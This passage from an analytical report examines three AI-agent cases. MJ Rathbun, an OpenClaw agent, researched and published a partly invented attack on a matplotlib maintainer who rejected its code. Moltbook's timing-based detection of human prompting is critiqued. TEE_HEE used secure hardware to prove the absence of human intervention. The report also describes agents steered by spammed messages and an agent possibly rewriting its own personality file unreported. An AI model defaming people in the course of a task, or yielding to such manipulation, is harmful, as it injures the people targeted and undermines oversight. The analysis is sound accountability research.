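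An operator can avoid this by announcing the stake, the account and the closing date before the run starts, and reporting the final balance whatever it is. A group test does the same for several systems at once. Vals AI gave six assistants the same train refund task and reported on all six, and First Proof fixes its ten problems in advance. For the second round, First Proof's organisers turned down offers to test AI companies' most advanced internal models and used only publicly available systems (Harvard FAS), which makes it easier for others to repeat the test.

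If nobody announced the run beforehand, a reader can still count only what the agent earns after the profit that made it famous, because past luck doesn't help with later trades. But this check works only if fame itself brings in no money, and Truth Terminal received many of its gifts because it was already famous.

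## MJ Rathbun: what the operator said and what the records show

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on a software developer who had turned down its code. Six days later, its operator came forward anonymously and denied having ordered the attack. The denial may well be true, but outsiders cannot check it because the operator never released the private messages to the agent.

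### The rejected code

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing graphs, with about 130 million downloads a month. Maintainers decide which proposed changes go into the code. After a surge of poor AI-written proposals, matplotlib's maintainers had begun to require that every contribution involve a human who understands the change.

On February 10 Rathbun, an OpenClaw agent, proposed a small change to make the library faster. Its account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, was ten days old, according to Longterm Wiki's *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident (2026)* (2026). Shambaugh closed the request because he had reserved the task for human beginners. Shambaugh (2026) writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent then looked into his past work and personal information and published a post accusing him of prejudice,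 insecurity and protecting "his little fiefdom". Some of the post's details were invented.

The agent gave its own account in a second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026). It had found that matplotlib once accepted a 25 percent speed-up from Shambaugh, whereas its own change was expected to give 36 percent. It wrote and published what it called a "scathing blog post", then linked to it under the rejected request. The first link had the wrong format, so it reposted the comment. According to Longterm Wiki, the attack came 30 to 40 minutes after the rejection. The agent apologised later that day.

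### Admissions and denials

In a statement that Shambaugh reproduces much of, the operator described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent's job was to find bugs in open-source scientific projects, fix them and submit the fixes. The operator had it set up scheduled reminders to look for suitable projects, check for mentions of itself and respond to comments. It was also supposed to blog often about its work and its dealings with people on GitHub, so that the operator could follow along without getting messages.

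The operator said their replies to the agent were typically five to ten words long, such as "what code did you fix?" and "respond how you want". When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator also shared the agent's personality file.

These admissions show more guidance than the "very little" the operator claimed to have given. The agent had been checking with a human before answering people, and the human told it to stop. A blog post about a rejected contribution was also the kind of post the operator had asked for. If the statement is accurate, the agent researched Shambaugh and decided to attack him on its own.

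The operator denied telling the agent to attack Shambaugh and denied reading the post before it appeared. Between those two denials, the operator wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The context suggests that the word "not" is missing, though taken literally the sentence is a confession. The operator said they replied only "you should act more professional" after the agent reported that people disliked the post.

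The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator apologizing to Shambaugh only "if" the experiment had harmed him.

### Shambaugh's evidence and odds

Before the operator came forward, Shambaugh compiled a record of the agent's public GitHub activity. It covered 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and showed actions at regular intervals day and night. The attack post appeared eight hours in. He took this as good evidence that an agent was acting autonomously at the time, but said it was still unclear whether the operator had directed the post.

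He later added other evidence. The agent had researched and written two posts of about a thousand words each, faster than a person could have done by hand. The posts had marks of AI prose, such as many dashes, bold type and lists, while the operator's statement wandered and contained spelling mistakes. The operator's statement also used curly apostrophes, as a word processor makes them, while the agent used straight ones. The personality file the operator shared matched one the agent had posted, except that the agent's copy lacked the last several lines.

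Shambaugh then gave odds for three explanations.

| Hypothesis | What the human did | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous operation | set up the agent, but did not order, review or approve the post | 75% |
| Directed attack | ordered the post, or saw it coming and approved it | 20% |
| Human posing as an AI | wrote the post, or prompted a chatbot for it by hand | 5% |

He still considered the operator's account "more probable than not" in a March interview with Weiss, *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*.

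### What 59 hours of activity can show

Continuous activity shows that an agent was running, but not what anyone had told it. *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026) explains that OpenClaw agents have a file of tasks that they check periodically without the user. This operator had also added scheduled reminders. Such an agent would stay active day and night whether or not its operator had ordered an attack.

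Suppose a reader starts by considering the three hypotheses equally likely. Suppose the reader also thinks 59 hours of activity is equally likely with or without an order to attack, but twenty times less likely if a person was posing as an AI. The odds become 20 to 20 to 1, or about 49 percent for an AI with an order, 49 percent for an AI without one, and 2 percent for a human impostor. The activity record therefore makes an impostor unlikely but doesn't help the reader decide whether there was an order.

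Speed and style don't separate them any better. An agent under orders would write just as fast and use just as many dashes. A person with a chatbot could produce much the same text, so this evidence doesn't rule out an impostor who used one.

Shambaugh conceded to Weiss that someone could have steered the agent for part of the 59 hours, since the attack took only one or two of them. Steering it would have taken little effort. An instruction such as "Write a blog post calling him out for this" is nine words long, well within the usual length of the operator's messages, so their shortness is very weak evidence of how much they influenced the agent.

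To get from even odds to 75 to 20, the remaining evidence has to be 3.75 times as likely if the agent acted alone as it would be if the operator directed it. Most of that evidence is weak. An operator who had ordered the attack would have good reasons to deny it, including public anger and the risk of a lawsuit. The matching personality files aren't independent support, because the operator could publish on the agent's blog and may have supplied both copies.

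The agent wrote on GitHub that its operator had corrected it only after the attack. But in the same discussion it claimed to have deployed itself and given itself the guidance, and Shambaugh advised against relying on it. It also quoted instructions to "work out issues with maintainers" and "not waste tokens arguing". Neither appears in the operator's account of that exchange, so either the agent got the wording wrong or the operator left something out.

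Shambaugh thinks the agent's apology is evidence against the operator being malicious, because a troll would be unlikely to apologise and then refrain from attacking anyone else. Financial Express' *It got rejected. Then it wrote a hit piece* infers from the apology that someone was monitoring the agent. Both could be right, since the operator admits asking for more professional behaviour after the complaints came in. That request would explain the apology, but it doesn't show who wanted the attack.

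The best argument that the agent acted autonomously is that the operator's story is believable. The agent had instructions to blog, to answer people without asking first and to push back, and nobody had much reason to expect that a quarrel over a minor speed-up would become famous. This makes odds of nearly four to one defensible, but the forensic work adds very little support for them.

### The sceptics' case

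Willison (2026) thought the attack looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do by itself, but noted that someone could also trivially prompt an agent to do it "while staying in full control". Daniel Feenberg, a reader of Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), objected that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt.

Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* gave some evidence for a human role. Before the attack, the agent's blog had carried what looked like a template, with blanks for the day's topic, a key insight and an interesting finding. Gizmodo concluded that a careless person had directed the agent to churn out overexcited posts. The operator later confirmed that the blogging was a human idea. But a person can order such posts without ordering an attack, so this evidence fits the autonomous hypothesis about as well as the directed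 one.

Évelyne, a commenter on Shambaugh's blog, found the attack too different in tone from the agent's other posts and suspected that an operator had been role-playing through the agent and took the rejection personally. Another commenter, "ag", thought it very unlikely that an AI had simply turned hostile. The commenter argued that an operator wouldn't have needed to ask for a "hit piece", because a request for an emotional response to discrimination would have been enough and a model would be less likely to refuse it.

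That last point weakens one argument for autonomy, but the improbability of a spontaneous attack is only weak evidence that the operator directed this one. According to Shambaugh, OpenClaw had reached hundreds of thousands of computers. If one agent in a hundred thousand would attack a critic unprompted, we should expect a few such attacks among that many agents, and the public would hear about those agents and not the ones that behaved well. Directed attacks may be rare too. Whether this attack was more likely spontaneous or directed depends on which kind is rarer, and Shambaugh had no figures for either.

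Someone launched a RATHBUN coin within two hours of the story spreading online, which suggested a possible motive. Shambaugh thinks opportunists with no connection to the operator probably created it. Longterm Wiki found no evidence of a link and reports that the agent had been closing messages about such coins as spam.

### Who wrote the personality file

Shambaugh's 75 percent covers two possible histories. In one, the operator wrote a combative personality file that predictably led to the attack, even if nobody intended it. In the other, the agent gradually rewrote the file. OpenClaw's standard file includes an invitation to do this: "This file is yours to evolve."

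The final version of the file began by calling the agent a "scientific programming God". The agent's instructions were to have strong opinions, support free speech and not let humans or AI "bully or intimidate you". The file's "only real rule" included not being an asshole, and the attack arguably broke it. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. It contained none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

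The operator could not say when the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added or changed, and mentioned that the agent had spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Some of the file reads like AI writing, but the free speech line refers to the "1st ammendment" and the opening has "Your" for "You're", mistakes that resemble the operator's prose ("dont ask me"). (A typo proved little about Truth Terminal, but that model had been imitating careless posts on X.) The file also required the agent to tell its user about any changes. If the agent rewrote the file, either it ignored that rule or the operator ignored the notices.

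The operator would be answerable under both histories, but the division of credit would differ. A personality file written before a run is human input that can shape the result without any work on the day, like the writing that Robin fed into a personalised model in Earp and colleagues' experiment. An operator who wrote "Don't stand down" chose the agent's defiance, though not its target. If the agent added the line itself, the operator contributed only the permission to edit and the lack of supervision.

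Shambaugh thinks the truth lies somewhere between the two histories and does not divide the 75 percent between them. An even split, used here only for illustration, would give each 37.5 percent. The chance that a human supplied the aggression would then be 62.5 percent, the sum of the chances that a person wrote the post (5 percent), ordered it (20 percent) or wrote a combative file (37.5 percent). On these figures, the attack would probably have been autonomous, but its hostility would probably have come from a person.

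Researchers could use the published file to test part of this. They could give a hundred agents this file and another hundred the standard one, reject the same code from all of them and count the attacks. If 30 agents with Rathbun's file attacked the maintainer and only one with the standard file did, most of the hostility would come from the file. They would have to repeat the test with several models, because the operator had switched between models from different companies. The result would not show who wrote the file or whether anyone also ordered the attack.

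### Odds in place of a verdict

The number of unreported interventions in this case is unknown, but recording only "unknown" would treat Rathbun like cases with no evidence at all. The summary at the head of Shambaugh's posts calls the attack "autonomous", which leaves out the one-in-four chance he gives to other explanations. Assigning a probability to each named hypothesis avoids both problems. It also lets a reader who distrusts the operator's denial change that one judgement and see how much the total changes.

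Each hypothesis has to state what the human did, and Shambaugh's mostly do. The hardest case to fit under them is one in which the agent reported the rejection and the operator replied "respond how you want". The operator would not have ordered an attack or approved the post, which did not exist yet, but the agent might not have attacked without that reply. Given the operator's habits, this may well be what happened, so it should be listed as a separate hypothesis.

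The odds are also one person's judgement, and that person was the target of the attack. Their value lies mainly in the list of evidence that comes with them, because it shows what is missing. GitHub's public record covers only what the agent did there. OpenClaw stores everything else on the user's own machine, with no central server, according to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026). The operator therefore held the records that could have decided the matter:

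- the messages to the agent between the rejection and the attack, which would include any order or approval
- the full text that the model received and produced while writing the post, including any reasoning
- the agent's daily logs, which it reads back at the start of a session
- every version of the personality file, with the date and author of each change
- the scheduled tasks, to see whether the agent was due to check its mentions at that hour
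- the login and command history of the virtual machine on which it ran, in case a person had typed the commands.

Shambaugh asked for the history of the personality file while he was still looking for the operator, but he later received only one version. An operator could edit any of these records before releasing them, a problem TEE_HEE's developers tried to solve with secure hardware. The companies whose models the agent used might hold partial records to check against the operator's, but the operator had switched between providers so that no single company would see everything the agent did.

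### Whether the answer matters to the victim

Shambaugh doesn't think the agent's degree of autonomy matters much to the rest of us, and calls it "a distinction with little difference". Either an operator ordered the attack, which would mean one person can now harass thousands of people with little effort and without a trace, or no one did, and software attacked a person who stood in its way. About a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, and the damage to his reputation would have been the same whoever had the idea.

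He is right about the harm, and largely right about responsibility, since an operator who lets an unsupervised agent publish under its own name is answerable for the result either way. The commenter "ag" replied that who did it matters a great deal, because users can pass off deliberate abuse as an innocent malfunction. Who did it also affects how to prevent the next attack. Making operators identifiable would deter people who order attacks, but it would do less to prevent attacks that nobody intends. Those call for better training, different standard files or a human check before an agent publishes anything about a named person.

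Apportioning credit depends on this distinction. If Rathbun had written a brilliant proof instead of a spiteful blog post, its operator would have wanted people to know who had the idea.

The goal of the coding project is graded "human", while the goal of the attack is "unknown". The choice among outputs is also "unknown", although Shambaugh's odds favour "AI". The actions are graded "AI" with a probability of about 95 percent, because the agent would have carried out the attack even if the operator had ordered it. The numbers of attempts and unreported interventions are unknown, and there is a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved the post.

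## Moltbook: detecting human intervention from posting times

On January 28, 2026, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit where AI agents post and people are only supposed to watch. Within days, agents seemed to be founding a religion, discussing their own consciousness and calling for the end of humanity. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) tried to work out how much of this behavior people had prompted, mainly from when the accounts posted. If the method worked, outsiders could detect human intervention without records from the operators.

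### A forum for AI that people could post on

Hindustan Times' *AI agents, Moltys, on Moltbook are reacting to humans* includes some of the posts that alarmed readers. An agent called eudaemon_0 wrote one titled "The humans are screenshotting us". Another agent published a manifesto for a "total purge" of humanity, and others proposed a language that only agents would use. The religion, Crustafarianism, had a lobster for a god. A man said on X that his agent had founded it: "my ai agent built a religion while i slept". In the post, which Storyboard18's *Moltbook explained* reproduces, he said that he had only given the agent access to the site, and that it had then designed the faith, written its theology and built its website.

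The security company Wiz soon found that Moltbook had left its database open to anyone. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Anyone could register more with a simple program. A person could also publish as an agent by sending the site an ordinary web request, because Moltbook could not check whether an AI had written the text. The database contained the keys to every account, so a stranger could post as any agent. For a time anyone could also rewrite existing posts, which Wiz confirmed by altering one.

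Given this ratio, the number of agents is a poor measure of how many independent participants there were. The ratio doesn't show that people wrote the posts, because an owner with 88 agents may let them all post without intervening. Some of the famous posts may not have come from Moltbook. Li cites an investigation by Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who traced several viral screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist on the forum.

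### Measuring the rhythm

Moltbook's agents typically run on OpenClaw, which has a "heartbeat" that wakes an agent on a schedule. Moltbook's instructions called for a visit every four hours or more. On each visit the agent reads the forum, decides whether to post and goes dormant again. But a person can tell the agent to post at any time, and Li reasoned that such prompts would make its posting times less regular.

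The method has four steps.

1. Take every account with at least five posts, which gives at least four gaps between posts. Leave out comments, because an agent may reply at once when somebody mentions it.
2. List the gaps in hours, dropping any shorter than a second as probable duplicates.
3. Divide the standard deviation of the gaps by their mean. The result is the coefficient of variation, or CoV.
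4. Class the account as autonomous if its CoV is below 0.5, as human-influenced if it is above 1, and as unclear in between.

Suppose the gaps between an agent's posts are 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours. The mean is 4 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.63 hours, so the CoV is about 0.16 and the agent counts as autonomous. If the gaps are 0.1, 0.2, 12, 1 and 30 hours, the mean is 8.66 hours and the standard deviation is about 11.6 hours, so the CoV is about 1.3 and the agent counts as human-influenced. Dividing by the mean allows comparison between an agent that posts hourly and one that posts daily.

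If a post is equally likely at every moment, the gaps between posts have a standard deviation equal to their mean over a long series, which gives a CoV of 1. The human-influenced class therefore consists of accounts whose posts are more bunched together than random posting would produce.

Li collected 226,938 posts by 55,932 accounts up to February 10. Only 9,838 accounts had posted often enough to classify.

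| Class | CoV | Accounts | Share of those classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | below 0.5 | 1,510 | 15.3% |
| Unclear | 0.5 to 1 | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| Human-influenced | above 1 | 5,387 | 54.8% |

The other 82 percent of accounts were not classified, so the method found human influence in slightly under a tenth of all accounts. The shares also depend on the length of the observation period. Li's first analysis covered ten days and accepted accounts with three posts, and it classed 26.5 percent as autonomous and 36.8 percent as human-influenced. Part of the change came from accounts that looked regular at first but became irregular over four more days, though their operators had not necessarily changed anything.

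### Six stories and their first authors

Li then searched for the earliest post on each of six subjects that had made headlines, and looked up the timing class of each post's author. He also compared how common each subject was before and after a shutdown of the site at the end of January.

| Subject | Timing of the first author | Fall in share of content after the shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | irregular | 2.5-fold (10.2% to 4.0%) |
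| Crustafarianism | irregular | 2.9-fold (0.51% to 0.18%) |
| Cryptocurrency | irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Anti-human manifestos | unclear | 7.2-fold (0.43% to 0.06%) |
| "My human" (agents on their owners) | too few posts | 3.9-fold (17.2% to 4.4%) |
| Secret languages | too few posts | 1.6-fold (0.75% to 0.48%) |

Li concluded that people had probably started the first four. He attributed the "my human" posts to Moltbook's own instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with, and he reached no conclusion about the secret languages. He stressed that none of the six began with a clearly autonomous account.

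That result is weak evidence, because only four of the first authors had a timing class. If we drew four accounts at random from the 9,838, there would be about a 51 percent chance (0.847⁴) that none were autonomous and about a 39 percent chance that at least three were irregular. The tracing would have come out much like this even if the subjects had nothing to do with human prompting.

The falls after the shutdown are no better as evidence. "My human" fell more steeply than consciousness or Crustafarianism, although Li doesn't think operators were behind it. A subject can evidently lose popularity for other reasons, such as the novelty wearing off.

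There is also evidence that software was running the account behind the first consciousness post. In *Autoreflection*, the philosopher Holly Lewis (2026) examined a public archive of Moltbook with sub-second timestamps. The post's author was apparently an agent called Dominus, which that same night published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one, faster than anyone could type. Li took the post's discussion of error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI as a sign of careful human writing, but language models produce such surveys easily. Someone may still have told Dominus what to write about, but its irregular posting doesn't show that anyone did.

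### The shutdown as a check

Li had no accounts whose operators' behaviour was known, so he used a shutdown to validate the method. A security breach had taken Moltbook offline, for 44 hours by his count, and the restart cancelled every agent's login. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 percent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 percent overall. He took this as confirmation that the irregular accounts were the ones where people intervened.

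But every agent needed a person to log it back in, however independently it had worked before. Agents whose owners were paying attention returned first. An attentive owner may prompt the agent all day, or may check once that it is running and then leave it alone.

The outage also distorts the measure it is supposed to validate. An agent with ten gaps of exactly four hours between posts and one of 44 hours, caused by the outage, would have a CoV of about 1.5. It would count as human-influenced even though it posted on schedule whenever the site was up. Li mentions no correction for this when describing the method. Accounts that had posted before the shutdown and came back soon after it would therefore tend to look irregular regardless of who was running them, which could explain much of the 87.7 percent.

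The comparison figure is also doubtful, because 36.9 percent fits the ten-day analysis, while the full dataset gives 54.8 percent. Li also writes in one place that human-operated agents returned first, and in another that heartbeat-driven agents resumed posting before human operators returned.

The check is too unreliable to support the classification. Even the dates are uncertain. The start and end times Li gives are about 68 hours apart, and Wiz first contacted Moltbook about the open database four hours after the supposed start. *Fast Response or Silence* (Eziz, 2026) uses another archive, which has no comments for almost 42 hours from the morning of January 31 but contains 38,166 posts from the same period. Its comments resume early on February 2, more than a day before the restart Li describes. Li acknowledges that he worked under extreme time pressure, relied extensively on AI tools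 for the analysis and may have left errors in it.

### Irregular agents that nobody prompted

If the method works, other signs of human involvement should be more common among irregular accounts. Li looked at promotional language, signs that a post completed an assigned task, and ownership by throwaway accounts on X. In the ten-day data, these rose slightly with irregularity. In the full data, the association was almost zero (0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, for both content and ownership). He interprets this as timing and content capturing different aspects of human influence. That is possible, since a person can prompt a thoughtful post and an unattended agent can advertise a coin, but it means the shutdown is the only evidence supporting the timing classes.

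Lewis lists several ordinary reasons an unprompted agent might post irregularly. Somebody mentions it, an outside event triggers it, the site limits its requests, its owner closes the laptop, or the account runs out of credit. The agent may also wake on schedule and decide not to post.

This last possibility matters more than it might seem. Suppose an agent wakes exactly every four hours and has the same chance *p* of posting each time. The CoV of its gaps is then

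√(1 − *p*).

If an agent posts on a quarter of its visits, its CoV is about 0.87, which counts as unclear. It would have to post on more than three-quarters of its visits to count as autonomous. An agent that posts only when it has something to say would usually fail this test, even though deciding whether to speak is part of autonomy. Bunched posts raise the CoV further. An agent that publishes three posts, one minute apart, every four hours has a CoV of about 1.4 without any human prompting.

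Real agents behaved in much the same way. *Form Without Function* (2026) examined the 100 most active accounts that were still running near the end of its data collection and classed 99 of them as irregular. Yet their median gaps were under four minutes, and one account performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. These figures include comments and use a lower threshold of 0.7, so they don't test Li's classes directly, but they show that highly irregular accounts can be plainly automated.

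Eziz also searched all comments on the site for a four-hour rhythm and found hardly any. Agents could still have been following the heartbeat, because thousands of them waking at different times would together post at a fairly steady rate. Half of all replies to comments came within 4.6 seconds, much too fast for a person to read the comment and write an answer, so a great deal of activity was automatic even without a visible four-hour schedule.

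### Regular agents under orders

Lewis writes, "Regularity can be dispositive; irregularity, only evidential." An account that posts on the hour, day and night for a week, is almost certainly a program. But as with MJ Rathbun's 59 hours of activity, the timing doesn't show what the program was told to do.

*When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that human-written files define a Moltbook agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, although some operators leave it more freedom than others. An operator could write "post a new verse of lobster scripture every four hours" and then leave the agent alone. The agent's CoV would be close to zero, and Li's method would class it as autonomous, even though a person had chosen the subject, the style and the schedule. At best, the method detects interventions during a run, so it can't be used to identify who set the goal.

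The agent eudaemon_0 illustrates this. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, a review of the site's first weekend, suspected some "direct human puppeteering" behind what seems to be this agent. Lewis found that it had published 6,224 comments in eleven days, nearly half of them within five seconds of the previous one. Two comments of more than 700 characters each appeared less than a millisecond apart. She concludes that such patterns rule out human puppeteering, but they only rule out a person typing each comment. A person could still have told the agent what to argue for. Eudaemon_0 wrote mostly about trust and security between agents, and its regular job was building its user a security tool for agents. Its interest in the subject may have come from the job, an instruction to promote the tool, or both.

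Standing instructions probably also account for at least some of the posts about consciousness. OpenClaw's default personality file includes the lines "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." Moltbook's instructions suggested starting a discussion about life as an AI agent. An agent that followed both might well write about its inner life without its operator asking it to. Li accepted this kind of explanation for the "my human" posts.

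When an agent writes about consciousness, its post becomes part of the input of every agent that reads it, as Fortune (2026) explained, and this prompts more posts of the same kind. A single human request could therefore lead to hundreds of posts that nobody requested. Li estimates that human influence halves after about 0.65 steps down a chain of replies, which would make such effects short-lived. However, this estimate is based largely on how quickly replies get shorter, and replies also got shorter in threads started by "autonomous" accounts, so it is weak evidence about whether an idea survived.

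### Studies that found a spontaneous society

Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) read the same forum very differently. In *Agents in the Wild*, they counted keywords in posts and comments by 27,269 agents and concluded that the agents had spontaneously developed governance, an economy and organised religion within three to five days. The counts show that agents wrote about these subjects, but without the operators' prompts, Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether the agents did so spontaneously.

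Some of their other findings suggest human involvement. Activity peaked during North American and European business hours, which they regard as indirect evidence that people ran most agents interactively. The pattern could also mean that people switched their computers off at night. About 13.7 percent of the agents showed signs of coordination, such as matching names or duplicate texts, and the largest operation used 136 names to post 2,411 copies of a message about creating crypto tokens.

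Their figures also show that the headlines were selective. Only 646 of 137,485 posts (0.47 percent) were hostile to humans, while 13,644 were favourable, so the screenshots people shared of the purge manifesto were not representative.

Larger datasets haven't settled whether the agents or their owners decided what to post. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed more than 4 million posts by about 185,000 active agents and found many of the statistical patterns of human communities, such as a few accounts producing much of the activity. These patterns could arise whether the agents chose their own subjects or thousands of owners chose for them. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) limits its conclusions to text that looks agent-like, because the researchers had not checked that the accounts were non-human.

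Li proposes a controlled experiment with agents whose prompting is known, and none of these later studies includes one. Researchers could run a few hundred agents on the forum, prompt half of them at recorded times, leave the rest alone and see how often the method tells them apart. They should also vary the standing instructions, since a method that detects prompting might still mistake an agent following those instructions for one acting independently.

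The goal is "unknown" for most of the viral posts. For Crustafarianism it would be "AI" if the operator's account is true, but nobody has confirmed that account. For the "my human" posts it is "shared", because Moltbook suggested the subject. The choice among outputs is "unknown". The actions behind any single post are also "unknown", because people could publish under an agent's name, although "AI" is very likely for most of what Dominus and eudaemon_0 posted. The viral posts came from a pool of about 227,000 posts in two weeks, and the number of unreported interventions is unknown.

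## TEE_HEE: using secure hardware to prove that nobody intervened

On October 29, 2024, an AI agent called TEE_HEE began posting on X from an account whose password its makers did not know. The makers were members of Nous Research, an AI company, and of Teleport, a project of Flashbots, which builds software for the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. They wanted to prove that no person was running the account. Andy Ayrey could not prove this for Truth Terminal because he approved its posts.

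Nous Research argued in its announcement, "Setting Your Pet Rock Free", that nobody can check an operator's promise not to interfere. A person who has seen a password cannot choose to forget it, and followers will not notice if a developer later posts from the account or changes the agent's program. The worry is realistic. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) cites developers who impersonated their own agents for financial gain. MJ Rathbun's operator later faced the same difficulty in proving non-interference.

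### How the makers locked themselves out

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer's processor that runs a program in isolation, so that even the machine's owner cannot read the program's data or alter the program while it runs. TEE_HEE used Intel's TDX, which isolates a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer inside the real one). TEE_HEE's virtual machine had no administrator login, so the makers could stop it but not look inside.

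The program took over the accounts in four steps.

1. The makers gave it the login details of an email account. They had chosen the provider Cock.li because it allows accounts with no recovery option.
2. The program checked that there was indeed no recovery option, then generated a new email password and kept it inside the TEE.
3. It logged in to X, changed that password too, and linked the account to the locked email address. It also removed any phone number and connected apps and ended all open sessions.
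4. It obtained an access token from X, which let it read and post without a browser. After that, it posted every 30 minutes.

The email account had to come first because anyone who controls it can ask X for a password reset. The agent's Ethereum wallet was simpler. Whoever knows a wallet's private key, a long secret number, controls its money, so the program generated the key inside the TEE and never sent it out.

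### Checking the program from outside

Outsiders still needed evidence that this was the program running, and attestation provides it. The processor calculates a hash of the software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character, and signs it with a key that traces back to Intel. An outsider can calculate the hash of the published software and check that they match.

Immediately after changing the passwords, TEE_HEE's program requested an attestation that included the X username. If the published code can't produce an attestation containing that name any other way, the attestation shows that the takeover had already happened. Somebody also has to check the code for back doors, such as a command that emails the password to the makers. Few followers could do this, but one competent critic would be enough to expose a back door.

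The comparison was harder than the announcement suggested. Nous Research wrote that anybody could download the public code and reproduce the fingerprint. But *truth of AI Agent*, by Phala, the company behind the virtual machine software, acknowledges that outsiders could not yet rebuild the base system exactly. They could inspect the finished software instead, but that takes more work than reading source code. By Phala's timeline, the makers also did not release the code until about three hours after the announcement.

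A settings file stayed secret because it contained access keys for outside services. A cryptographic proof confirmed that the file named the right application without revealing the rest. The proof would still have been valid if the hidden part had included an instruction to the agent, so a sceptic would also need to confirm that the application ignored any such instruction.

### What the makers could still do

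The makers said they could unplug the single machine that ran the agent. This would silence it altogether, but they could not block individual posts as Ayrey could. The power to shut an agent down also bears on responsibility. A developer interviewed for Hu, Liu and Rong's *Trustless Autonomy* (2025) thought his team remained legally responsible for its agent because it controlled whether the agent kept running, even though someone else had launched the associated coin.

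After seven days, the program printed the account credentials to a log so that the makers could recover the account or give it to another AI. Yet the project's documentation, copied by Ecosyste.ms (2024), lists an irreversible transfer of control as a core requirement for true autonomy. From November 5, a post by the makers would have looked the same as a post by the agent. Signing each of the agent's posts with the wallet key would have let readers tell the two apart. The announcement mentions this technique but does not say that TEE_HEE used it.

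The largest gap was that the most important part of the work, generating the text, happened outside the secure hardware. The TEE contained the agent's memory and the code that called the language model, but the model ran through OpenRouter, an outside service that the makers openly said they were trusting. OpenRouter had no obvious reason to cheat, but attestation could show only that the program posted the text it received, not that a language model had written it.

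Somebody launched a token called $TEE 34 minutes after the announcement, and it reached a nominal value of $45 million. The attestation data can show that the program did not create the token, but they cannot show whether a maker launched or bought it from a private wallet. The public had to rely on the makers' word for that. Phala therefore claims too much when it says the data make it easy to verify that the agent had no link to the token.

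### Which of the five questions attestation answers

| Question | What attestation can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal? | nobody rewrote the program after launch | who wrote its goal and personality |
| Who chose among the outputs? | no person approved individual posts | whether the makers would have stopped an agent they disliked |
| Who carried out the actions? | the program controlled the account | who or what wrote the text from OpenRouter |
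| How many attempts were there? | nothing | discarded versions and unannounced agents |
| What intervention went unreported? | nobody used the passwords or altered the program | steering through messages and hidden settings |

Attestation can protect a goal from tampering without revealing where the goal came from. *TEE.CEO* describes an agent with two personalities in separate TEEs. One runs "alongside tee_hee_he", and the other has a stated target of collecting as much private information as possible, with provable deletion. A valid attestation would show that this target was still in place but would be no evidence that the agent had chosen it.

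Attestation does not show how many attempts a team made, because the team could run twenty attested agents and announce only the funniest. TEE_HEE's two code repositories would not necessarily include the personalities that its makers had tried and dropped, and one of the repositories dates from the morning of the launch.

### Steering an agent by talking to it

An agent that reads social media takes input from anyone, including its makers. Spore.fun provides the best evidence of how much this matters. Marvin Tong and the Phala team launched the platform in December 2024. Its agents ran in TEEs, issued their own crypto tokens and paid for their own computing. An agent could produce offspring if its token became worth $500,000.

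For *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) collected 17,214 posts by the original agent over about four months, of which 16,268 (94.5 percent) were replies. The agents stored every mention in memory, where it influenced later posts. Trolls discovered that they could repeat an insult until an agent began repeating it too. One of the developers told Hu and colleagues that people had spammed an agent with messages about "Betty's token" until it believed it owned that token.

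None of this required breaking into the hardware, which prevents tampering with a program but doesn't stop people from persuading it through messages. An operator could steer an attested agent the same way from an anonymous account, and although the messages would be public, nobody would know the operator had sent them. To rule this out, the maker could have the agent ignore all messages during a test, or publish everything the agent read so that others could rerun it without the suspicious messages.

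### Attested agents after TEE_HEE

Spore.fun's founding rule was that only AI could create AI, but its developers rewrote the procedure for launching offspring twice because automated traders were buying up the new tokens immediately. They also kept a kill switch. Hu and Rong acknowledge that the patches were crucial to later generations' survival, so the developers deserve part of the credit for it.

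Adam and Eve, two offspring with identical code, disagreed when a developer proposed letting the community contribute traits to their own offspring. Adam rejected the idea and Eve welcomed it. Hu and Rong call Adam's response "unprompted", although the developer had raised the subject. They attribute the difference to the agents' separate memories and to chance. By May 2025 only the original agent was still running. X could have silenced any of the agents, since it limits how much accounts can post and can suspend those it considers manipulative.

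Recent work addresses some of TEE_HEE's gaps. Grigor and colleagues report that secure graphics processors can now run state-of-the-art language models with overhead of up to about 30%. An operator with a downloadable model could therefore do without OpenRouter. *AI Identity* (2026) describes SVIP, a technique for showing that a particular model produced a particular output. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes attesting an agent's model, tools and standing instructions together, which would help with hidden settings.

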